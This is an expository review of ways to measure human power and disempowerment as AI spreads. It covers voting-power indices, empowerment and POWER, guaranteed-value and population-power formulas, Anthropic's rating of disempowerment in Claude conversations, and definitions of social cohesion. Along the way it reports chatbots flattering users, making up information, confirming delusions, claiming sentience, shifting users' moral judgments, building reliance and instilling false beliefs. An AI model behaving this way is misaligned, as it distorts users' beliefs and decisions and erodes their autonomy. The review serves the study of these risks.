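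Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They want researchers to monitor this state as a point of irreversibility. A committee of five people that requires unanimity on everything has the same structure, and so does a country in which three generals must agree on every decision. Researchers therefore have to look at the coalition's members to tell whether humans or AI systems hold the power. The model is useful for detecting both of the outcomes that Davidson and Kulveit disagree about, provided that researchers report the members of each coalition along with its size.

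### Voting rules and voting records

The Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes that every vote is a fair coin toss. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. They define a voter's power as the probability that a party wins if the voter supports it, minus the probability that it wins if the voter supports its rival. Like Dahl's *M*, this measure is a difference between two conditional probabilities, and it equals the Penrose-Banzhaf index when every vote is a fair coin toss.

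If people voted at random, the chance that one vote decided an election would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. A voter in a city with a million voters would have a tenth of the chance of one in a town with 10,000. Gelman and colleagues found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, which would give the city voter about a hundredth of the town voter's chance. Real elections in large places are close less often than they would be if people voted at random.

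Small committees can deviate from the assumption too. If each of the five members independently votes yes on 90% of proposals, the other four split evenly, and so leave the result to the fifth, only about 5% of the time. That is far below the 0.375 chance under the assumption. Both figures are correct. The higher one measures the power the rules give each member before anyone knows the issues, which Napel considers useful for designing institutions and comparing roles. The lower one measures how much each vote matters in practice.

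The experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* supports the first use, measuring the effect of voting rules. Participants bargained over votes in supervised online chat rooms that kept out most other political influences. Two standard indices matched the power of blocks of votes, while the other indices and a simple count of votes did not. The experiment does not contradict Gelman and colleagues, because it removed the loyalties and shared opinions they found in real elections.

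The most important fact to observe about AI systems is how often they agree. If two AI systems on the committee vote the same way on a fraction *a* of proposals and everyone's votes are otherwise random, each human's power is 0.5 − *a*/4. That is 0.375 if the systems agree half the time, as independent voters would, and 0.275 if they agree on 90% of proposals. Two systems built on the same underlying model might agree that often without anyone having linked them, and no one could tell this from the committee's rules.

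Researchers can also choose a different index. In a unanimous vote of five, nobody is decisive, because the proposal would pass even if one member changed sides. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) therefore counts partial as well as full influence. Some indices account for alliances that exist before a vote, which could suit the AI pair. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adds another index of this kind and acknowledges that no single index suits every decision.

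Decentralised organisations would be a good place to try these measures because they keep detailed voting records. Researchers would need a baseline from before AI agents joined, because voting power in these organisations can already be highly concentrated. *Toward Web 4.0* cites studies that found average participation of 6.3%, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of the voting power. In more than 370 proposals at two such organisations, Compound and Uniswap, as few as three to five voters could determine most outcomes. If researchers found after the agents joined that four voters could settle most questions, the agents would not have caused that concentration. They might even reduce it by making it easier for small holders to vote.

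### From votes to menus

Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, extend the idea of a decisive vote to other kinds of choice. They consider a person's menu, the set of outcomes the person could bring about by changing their own request while everyone else's stayed the same. A voter's menu contains both yes and no if their vote decides the result, and only one of them otherwise. Under random voting, the Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore the probability that a voter's menu contains both.

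One formal approach defines "freedom" as a person's influence over outcomes that matter to that person, and "power over others" as influence over outcomes that matter to others. For example, if three tenants take turns choosing among three empty flats, the first can choose from three flats, the second from two, and the last has only one. The first tenant also has power over the others, because taking a flat removes it from their options.

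Suppose the housing office's AI predicts each tenant's favourite flat and assigns it without asking. If the favourites differ and the predictions are right, every tenant gets their favourite. But each tenant's menu has shrunk to one flat, because a tenant who asked for another would not get it. Basteck and Lojkine make the same point with a slave whose master is kind, and with a citizen who cannot vote but agrees with the majority.

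They also prove a connection between freedom and wellbeing for systems in which nobody gains by misreporting their wishes, assuming that any outcome could be someone's favourite. One system gives a person at least as large a menu as another in every situation if and only if it gives that person at least as good an outcome in every situation. Good results whatever the person wants are therefore strong evidence of freedom, while a good result on one occasion is weak evidence.

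Researchers could therefore test the AI's allocations by checking whether the office now offers something different to tenants whose needs have changed, for example after an injury made stairs difficult. The proof covers only systems that reward honest requests, so it would not apply to an office where tenants do better by exaggerating.

Menus are easy to compare when one contains everything in the other. If a tenant could choose only flat A yesterday and can choose A or B today, the menu has grown. If the choice was between A and B and is now between B and C, neither menu contains the other, so they can't be ranked this way. Scoring menus with a single number requires deciding how much each reachable outcome should count.

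### Counting reachable futures

Empowerment is one way to measure the range of outcomes a person can reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explains it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow. This is the most information, in bits, that the resulting state can carry about the action. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. A control panel with ten buttons that lead to only four different results gives its user log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and adding more buttons that lead to the same four results does not increase it.

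Unreliable results reduce the number of bits. Suppose a tenant can ask the office for a repair now or later, and the office does the opposite 10% of the time. The choice would be worth 1 bit if the office were reliable, but with these errors it is worth about 0.53 bits. At an error rate of 50% it would be worth nothing, because the request would no longer affect the result.

Empowerment does not measure how much anyone values the outcomes. A tenant who can choose among 16 patterns of wallpaper has 4 bits of empowerment, and one who can choose whether to stay or leave has 1 bit. If the office's AI took away the choice to stay or leave and added the choice of wallpaper, the tenant's empowerment would rise.

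In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER that does include value. It is roughly the average of the best result an agent can achieve across many possible goals. Suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome can expect a value of 0.5. Being able to choose the better of two raises this to 0.67 on average, and the best of three to 0.75, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

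Turner and colleagues also proved that, for most goals in such a spread, the best plan favours situations with more reachable options. Their theorem is a formal version of the argument that AI systems will seek power whatever their goals. But the result depends on the assumed spread of goals. Oberman (2026) accepts this objection, which he credits to Thorstad and Tarsney, and defines power without a spread of goals in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*.

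The same assumption can determine which of two people counts as more powerful. Suppose Ana has lost her home and can move to either of two towns, while Ben can only stay where he is. If people are equally likely to value each outcome at anything from 0 to 1, Ana's expected value is 0.67 and Ben's is 0.5. If most people care a great deal about staying, staying might instead have an average value of 0.9, and each move a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Ana's expected value is then 0.33 and Ben's is 0.9. Surveys could show what people value now, but a measure of power is supposed to cover goals people might adopt later, and there are no surveys of those.

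### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee when part of their behaviour follows an AI's advice. He considers every goal the person might have, and for each one he asks how well the person's best plan would turn out if the AI gave the worst possible advice. For a goal *u*, the guaranteed value is:

*W* = max over the person's plans of (min over the AI's messages of the value achieved)

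A person's power has clearly fallen only if the guarantee is no better for any goal and worse for at least one. If a change improves the guarantee for some goals and worsens it for others, the definition does not determine whether the person gained or lost power.

The amount of behaviour that follows the advice can change with use. Oberman calls this amount ε, where 0 means that the advice has no effect on what the person does and 1 means that the person always follows it. If each round of use builds reliance at a constant rate, then:

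next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly each round builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

For example, a person learning a language might use an AI to plan each evening, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. Every evening they can practise, which is worth 1 to them, or watch television, which is worth 0. Without the AI they would always practise. Their reliance on the AI, ε, starts at zero, reaches 0.1 after one evening, 0.19 after two and about 0.60 after ten, and eventually settles near η/(η + δ) = 0.83. If the AI always advised television, the person would practise only on the evenings when they ignored it, so the guaranteed share of the value is 1 − ε, or about 0.40 after ten evenings.

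Reliance built up in this way takes longer to lose. If the person kept using the AI but its messages built no further reliance, ε would shrink by 2% an evening and take about 34 evenings to fall from 0.60 to 0.30. If the person also got worse at managing alone, the guarantee would be lower still. For example, someone who would now practise on only 70% of the evenings when they ignored the AI could guarantee about 0.28 after ten evenings instead of 0.40. Oberman's formula leaves out this loss of skill, as well as people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

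The AI in this example may well advise practicing every evening, and the person would then not actually lose anything. Oberman's measure still shows a loss because it counts power that the AI could use. He connects the measure to Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on the master's goodwill. The more familiar view is that people are free when nobody interferes with them.

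The worst case may be too pessimistic to be a measure of power. An airline passenger can guarantee very little against a pilot who wants to crash, but few people would say that flying disempowers passengers. Pettit's theory can explain why. Under it, the objection is to arbitrary power, which nothing forces to respect the interests of the people subject to it, and pilots are constrained by licences, colleagues and a strong interest in landing safely. Oberman's formula includes every message the AI could send, even those that a regulator or a second opinion would quickly expose. A fairer measure would leave those out, and researchers would then need evidence about which kinds of bad advice go undetected.

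### Adding up power across people

Testing a claim about the power of many people requires deciding how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase human power, but it can also describe power in a society.

One measure of power starts with a single person. For each possible goal, *p* is the estimated probability that the person would reach it if they tried, given what they know and how others behave. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of all the *p*². It is measured in bits, like empowerment. Someone who can choose between a new boiler and new windows, and is sure to get whichever they choose, has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Now suppose someone can enter one of two draws, each of which awards one of two repairs by coin toss, and all four repairs are different. That person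 has four possible goals, each with a probability of one half, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and their power is log₂(1) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones.

The measure also takes mistakes into account, so more options can mean less power. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. Their power is 1.8 bits with 5 options, peaks at 2.4 bits with 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because they then usually pick something they didn't want. Empowerment for someone who makes no mistakes would rise from 2.3 bits with 5 options to 6.6 bits with 100. An AI adviser that narrowed 100 tariffs to 19 would raise this person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. The same action could also count as agenda control if the AI chose the 19 to suit the energy company.

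The list of goals plays the same role here as the distribution of goals in POWER. Every goal counts equally, so splitting "a warm flat" into "a flat with radiators" and "a flat with underfloor heating" can increase a person's score without changing their life. Heitzig and Potham (2025) do not treat each individual state of the world as a goal, partly because the measure would then behave badly when someone described the world in more detail.

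*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula for a whole population's total power from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. Some are familiar from welfare economics. The total should not depend on people's names, and it should rise when anyone gains power and nobody loses any, or when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. A less familiar axiom requires that adding an infinitely powerful person leave the total unchanged. Another requires that delaying everyone's achievements equally not change which of two situations ranks higher.

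These conditions force a particular formula. If people who are unaffected by a change make no difference to how it ranks, the total has to be built from a sum of separate terms, one for each person. An infinitely powerful person can then add nothing to the sum, so each person's term has to shrink towards zero as their power grows. An equal delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, and only an exponential term keeps the ranking stable when that happens. With one further condition that fixes the units, the total power of a population is:

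*P* = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

*I* is one person's power in bits, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how much inequality affects *P*. Suppose ten people have 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, *P* is −2.32. If nine of them fall to 0.5 bits while the tenth, who owns an AI company, rises to 20, average power rises from 1 bit to 2.45, but *P* falls to −2.67. A researcher would report that AI had empowered this group if they used the average, but disempowered it if they used *P*.

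The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who also started at 1 bit can make up for the loss. They admit that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

In a large population, however, the protection can be weak. With ξ = 1, which the 2025 paper suggests as an example, one person's gain of a bit cannot compensate for another's loss of their last bit, but two people gaining a bit each compensate for it exactly. To rule out such a trade with everyone else in a country of 330 million people, ξ would have to be about 28. Whether the measure would accept a policy that leaves a small minority with no choices at all depends on where ξ is set between 1 and 28, and observing the minority or the majority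 cannot determine that value.

The formula also makes larger populations look weaker. Ten more people with 1 bit each would lower *P* from −2.32 to −3.32, although nobody had lost any power. This follows from the axiom that adding an infinitely powerful person leaves the total unchanged, since adding anyone less powerful must then reduce it. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into problems of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be. A researcher comparing years could avoid this effect by averaging the terms inside the logarithm instead of summing them. Both groups would then score 1 bit.

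*P* measures only the power of humans. If AI systems became a thousand times more powerful while people kept all their options, *P* would not change. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI pursuing their objective might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, and doubt that this is necessarily bad if people gain as well. Kulveit and colleagues would count some such cases as relative disempowerment. *P* can therefore be used to test only the absolute form of their claim.

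Heitzig and Potham also note that an AI following their objective might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate and reach more of their goals. This would raise *P*, but it is hard to accept as empowerment because it would also increase situational disempowerment, which includes having inaccurate beliefs.

### Data for the formulas

Data for a whole society are not readily available for any of these measures. The measures differ in how much data a researcher would have to collect and what they would have to assume.

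| Measure | What researchers would need to observe | What they would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf index | The voting rule, plus voting records if the index is to describe practice | Which decisions count |
| Coalition metrics | Who can settle each decision, formally or informally, year by year | When a human who approves an AI's decision counts as deciding |
| Menus | What people would have got if they had asked for something else | Which outcomes matter to whom |
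| Empowerment | How often each possible action leads to each result | Which results count as different |
| POWER | What people can reach, and how well it serves each goal | How likely each goal is |
| Guaranteed value | How often people follow advice against their own judgment | Which bad advice to include in the worst case |
| Heitzig and Potham's *P* | Every person's chance of reaching each goal | The list of goals and the value of ξ |

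The voting rule is the easiest item to obtain, but it may show little about who decides. In the imagined housing office, the official's signature is still required, so every decisive coalition includes a human, even though officials now sign nearly all of the AI's drafts unchanged. Boudreaux suggests that researchers track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI has authority over. RAND is working on "agency audits" that would assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

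An override rate alone can mislead, because officials should rarely override drafts that are nearly always right. Planting errors in some drafts can provide an estimate of how much officials rely on them. Suppose officials working alone choose the wrong repair 5% of the time, and choose it 43% of the time when the draft recommends it. If a fraction ε of their decisions simply follows the draft, the share of wrong choices should be 0.05(1 − ε) + ε. Setting this equal to 0.43 gives ε = 0.40. An official who checks every draft and one who approves every draft unread might have the same override rate on ordinary days, but on this test ε would be close to zero for the first and close to 1 for the second.

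To estimate η and δ, researchers would have to repeat the test as officials gained experience with the AI, and again after some weeks without it. Those weeks would also show whether officials could still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise to do so. An office could suspend its AI for a week each year and record how accurately and quickly its staff made repair decisions. If accuracy fell from 95% to 80% over five years, the officials would have less power to manage without the AI, even if the rules, voting records and override rate had not changed.

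## Measuring disempowerment in conversations with AI

Testing officials with planted errors requires their employer's cooperation, and takes several years if the aim is to watch reliance grow. Chatbot companies already have records of people relying on AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma worked. Two of the four, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers turned one definition of disempowerment into numbers, and each step slightly changed what the numbers measure.

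Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they chose a kind of disempowerment that one conversation might reveal. They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

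Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the area is degraded scrubland when in fact endangered species live there. Or the person might know the facts but be pressured, without noticing, to put economic needs ahead of the environment. Or they might know the facts and want to protect the forest but, because they are short of time, let an AI write a public comment that fails to express their position.

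The definition leaves out several things that people often call disempowerment. Changed behaviour does not count by itself, because designers usually intend technology to change behaviour. Deference, such as a child's to a parent, counts only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the person's values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on them. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

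Oberman reaches the opposite verdict on a similar case. A driver asks an AI assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone. The driver is not situationally disempowered, because their goals have not changed and they still arrive. On Oberman's measure, the driver has lost power because they can guarantee less than before. Sharma's team is not entirely consistent on this point, writing that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities", but also that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond".

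### From the definition to a rating

People seldom tell a chatbot what their values are, so it is hard to judge from a conversation whether an action fits them. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, the possibility that a conversation could have one of the three effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could disempower patients by controlling their access to prescription drugs and shaping how they understand their own health. A doctor who acts in a patient's interest has this potential but does not disempower the patient.

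A conversation could score none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential:

| Level | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgments | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is accurate and corrects mistakes | The AI helps users to clarify their own values | Users decide, and the AI helps with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | The AI flatters users or lets small errors pass | Users sometimes ask for the AI's opinion but keep the final say | Users ask for direction on minor decisions |
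| Moderate | The AI supports questionable beliefs | Users regularly ask the AI to judge right and wrong | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | Users systematically leave moral judgment to the AI | Users hand over many decisions in different parts of life |

In the forest example, the false claim about scrubland could be rated severe, because that level includes made-up information. Subtle pressure on the person's values would probably be rated mild if they still seemed to be making up their own mind. The public comment would get the same rating whether or not it matched the person's views, because the action scale measures how much people hand over to the AI. The scales for value judgments and actions therefore largely measure deference, which the researchers say is not disempowering in itself.

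The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment itself: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233, or about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Finally, a model summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

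### Checking the ratings against people

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a four-level scale a rater who called everything mild would be within one level of the right answer for every conversation except the severe ones. The study's best-known results are about those severe conversations.

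A single labeller also cannot show how much people would disagree with each other. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label chat messages for signs such as delusional thinking, then compared its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and people and 0.613 among the people themselves. The model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but people also differed a good deal over how to label the messages.

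A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that such a low rate could come entirely from misreadings of harmless conversations. Claude found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. If it had wrongly given that label to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it rated, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the cases. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate, because at that rate it would find only half an error on average.

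Errors could also have lowered the rate. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of those that the full rating scored as moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers caution against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. They found, for instance, that the scale for treating the AI as an authority had picked up conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

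The rater and the chatbot it judged were also both Claude models. If Claude tends to miss flaws in some kinds of advice when giving it, it may also miss them when rating it. Having another company's model rate the same conversations would test this. The researchers have published their prompts, so others could also rate conversations with other assistants. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches a set of lessons on AI to the scheme's three kinds of distortion but does not include a new measurement of disempowerment.

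### What the ratings found

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Depending on how far the three overlap, between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 700 conversations showed severe potential for at least one of them. When moderate cases are included, potential for distorted actions is the most common, with 13,172 conversations, compared with 7,200 for distorted beliefs.

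About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability. Both the potential for disempowerment and the signs that it had happened mostly became more common as the amplifying factors became more severe. These rates are per conversation, and the rate per person could be very different. Suppose 100 people have 3,000 conversations in a week and 10 of those conversations show severe vulnerability. If 10 different people had them, 10% of users showed severe vulnerability, but if one person had all 10, only 1% did.

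The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. In the relationship conversations, Claude sometimes declared a partner "toxic" or wrote complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged. The users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts, and Anthropic describes the users as voluntarily giving up their agency. The study has no baseline for what people would have heard without AI, for example from a friend who might also call the partner toxic.

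Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%, while the researchers found no cases of actual distorted value judgment. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But they had only a handful of known cases for testing their detection method, so false alarms could have inflated the figures.

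Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause. The rise also occurred within the high-risk subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot explain all of it.

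The measured rate may have risen because better models gave users fewer simple mistakes to complain about. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations had disempowerment potential and 40 were complaints about simple mistakes. If better models cut the complaints to 10 and nothing else changed, those 5 conversations would make up 7% of the remaining 70, although no more people were at risk.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, on all three scales. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, but the researchers used regret to identify these cases, so this result is nearly circular. The rate stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that people often do not notice when they have done so.

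User approval matters because developers use it in training, often through a preference model that predicts which response people would like best. In a test on 360 invented prompts, one of Anthropic's preference models did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering responses.

Anthropic later measured a narrower behaviour, sycophancy, such as giving undeserved praise or backing down when challenged. In conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic 9% of the time, rising to 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates can't be compared with 1 in 1,300 because they cover only requests for guidance and count Claude's behaviour whatever its effect on the user. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Sycophancy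 is easier to rate because the rater does not need to know the user's values, but a chatbot that isn't sycophantic could still make people's decisions for them.

### Whose values count as authentic?

Two parts of the definition need a standard for a person's authentic values. The researchers treat values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and hold that people must discover their own. This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of good values, but it has the same problem as Lukes's idea of real interests. The person in the forest example might always have supported conservation but decide, after talking to an AI about unemployment in the town, that jobs matter more. The researchers do not say which view would be authentic.

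In practice, measures of disempowerment rely on regret, which is an unreliable sign. People can regret an honest message because it ended a friendship, and people whose values have shifted may feel no regret at all. A better approach is to record people's judgments before and after a conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) did this with 53 people, who rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The control chatbot had no effect, but the other moved their judgments in the intended direction by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shift was larger two weeks later.

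The participants were unaware of any attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, so their side of a transcript might have contained no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment shows that the chatbot changed their judgments, which could not be established from a transcript alone, but it does not show that the original judgments were the authentic ones.

People's own accounts can also contradict a transcript rating. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom mainly used ChatGPT. They most often reported a stronger ability to shape their own lives. One participant, called Angela in the paper, described her chatbot as an "advisor" and a "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave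 her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A rater reading her conversations might well have found severe potential for distorted judgments and actions.

Angela may be right about her life, or she may have given up control of it without noticing. Beacock and colleagues, whose study Google funded, warn that feeling more capable may not bring material gains or lasting skills. For 12 participants, they also interviewed a friend or relative, who could sometimes contradict what the participant said. A study of transcripts lacks this outside view.

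### What a single conversation leaves out

Dependence usually develops over many conversations. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 people through 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that their ways of using the chatbot formed early and soon stabilised. A rater who saw only a later session could not tell whether the user had once been more independent. The length of a single conversation also matters. In one of Oberman's worked examples, an AI that seeks approval has a reason to build up a user's reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15.

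Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. But because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the study cannot show how common such harm is. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), general-use chat logs have a different problem, which is that they do not capture the long exchanges of vulnerable people. A study that followed a random sample of users for a year, with their consent, would avoid both problems.

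The definition also does not depend on how many options a person has. The researchers intend this, and hold that anyone can be empowered, whether a prisoner or a millionaire. A prisoner who understands their sentence, knows what matters to them and acts on it counts as fully empowered, although measures of reachable futures would give that prisoner very little power. A millionaire who believes a false rumour would count as less empowered than the prisoner.

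This omission limits what the study can show about society. Suppose the imagined housing office abolishes appeals because its AI rarely makes mistakes. A tenant who understands the change, objects to it and writes an honest letter of complaint has less influence than before but is not situationally disempowered. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

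They connect the two through competition. They expect people working with AI to compete with people working without it before AI systems compete with people directly. If the teams with AI are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people alone would not have expressed, then important work in the economy and culture may drift away from human values. Testing this would require comparing the work of people with and without AI, which the study does not do.

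The ratings are also least informative about the work where this competition is likely to be strongest. A programmer who accepts Claude's code without reading it would probably be rated "none", because the screening step removes purely technical requests and the action scale treats technical help as harmless. The low rate for software development is therefore not evidence against gradual disempowerment. The high rate for relationships is not evidence for it either, since a person can let a chatbot write their love letters and still vote, strike or run a company as they choose.

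Beacock and colleagues found that people who felt more capable in their own lives generally did not feel better able to influence government, the labour market or technology. A German actor in their study said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." The participants were early adopters in 2025, not a representative sample, and feeling powerless does not prove that someone has lost influence. Still, a measure of situational disempowerment would miss such a loss if it were real.

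Public consultations on developments like the one in the forest example could test both levels. Residents would first record their views privately, and researchers would then randomly assign half of them to write their comments with an AI. If the AI-assisted comments matched the private views less closely than the other comments, the AI would have distorted what people expressed. To find out whether residents had also lost collective influence, researchers would need to study consultations in many towns, some with AI-assisted comments and some without, and compare how often the final decision followed what most residents had privately wanted.

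## Defining social cohesion and turning it into numbers

A town whose people distrust everyone on the other side of the river is not cohesive, even if nobody there is situationally disempowered. Social cohesion concerns relations among people and groups, and researchers disagree about which relations count. In 1999 the sociologist Paul Bernard criticized it as only a "quasi-concept". As the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Defining and Measuring Social Cohesion* explains, he meant that the term gets some scientific authority from data analysis but is vague enough for politicians to adapt to "the meanderings and necessities of political action".

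Governments have adapted the concept of social cohesion in different ways. In the 1990s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that economic restructuring could threaten social cohesion. It didn't define the term, but seems to have meant social stability. The French government's 2004 plan for social cohesion covered employment, housing and equal opportunities. After riots in northern England in 2001, British officials worried about a lack of cohesion between communities and turned to citizenship lessons and English-language training. *Measuring Social Cohesion* (Link, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) quotes the terms of reference of an Australian royal commission on antisemitism, which equate social cohesion with "the national consensus in support of democracy, freedom and the rule of law".

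This flexibility helps a government that wants to put unrelated programmes under one heading, but it makes claims about AI hard to test. Widespread job losses would damage cohesion as the French plan defined it, since employment was one of its three parts, but they might not change Australians' support for democracy.

### What cohesion is and what causes it

In 2006 Joseph Chan, Ho-Pong To and Elaine Chan argued that many definitions of social cohesion confuse it with its causes or effects. They defined cohesion as a state of affairs in the "vertical and the horizontal interactions among members of society". Horizontal interactions are between citizens, and vertical ones are between citizens and the state or other major institutions. A cohesive society has attitudes and norms that include trust, a sense of belonging and a willingness to participate and help, along with the behaviour that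 expresses them. Separating attitudes from behaviour for each kind of interaction gives a grid with four cells.

| | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Between citizens | Trust in fellow citizens, willingness to help people from other groups, a sense of belonging | Volunteering, donating, joining associations, forming alliances across groups |
| Between citizens and the state | Trust in public figures, confidence in institutions | Voting and other political participation |

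*Charting the State of Social Cohesion in Hong Kong* (Chan and Chan, 2006) used this scheme in the city's first survey of social cohesion. The scheme leaves out income, equality and shared values, so researchers can use it to study whether any of them makes a society more cohesive.

The definition is still fairly loose, because its attitudes and norms "include" the ones listed but aren't limited to them. A Chilean research centre adopted it for two measures, one for Chile and one for comparing Latin American countries. Both count public safety and distributive justice, which the definition doesn't mention. The Latin American measure has five headings, and none covers belonging or willingness to help. A drop in either would therefore count as a loss of cohesion under the definition but might not affect the measure.

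*The essentials of social cohesion* (Schiefer and van der Noll, 2017) reviews how other researchers had defined the term and finds more overlap than critics had assumed. Most definitions share three dimensions: social relations, identification with a place such as a country or region, and orientation towards the common good. The paper treats shared values, inequality and quality of life as causes or consequences of cohesion.

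A review of usage can show what most researchers mean by a word, but not what they should mean. Some institutions deliberately include inequality in the definition. In 2004 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, defined cohesion as a society's capacity to ensure the welfare of all its members, "minimising disparities and avoiding polarisation". The sociologist Regina Berger-Schmitt had earlier divided cohesion into two dimensions, one for social ties and one for inequality and exclusion. Under the Council's definition, a country with friendly, trusting neighbours but a wide gap between rich and poor would fall short.

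### Five measures compared

Delhey and colleagues reviewed five measures that compare whole societies. The Social Cohesion Radar comes from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and VALCOS (from the French for "values and social cohesion") uses the European Values Study. The other three draw on the Afrobarometer surveys, the World Values Survey and a mixture of surveys and official statistics.

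| Measure | What counts as cohesion | Indicators | Countries | Years | How researchers combine them |
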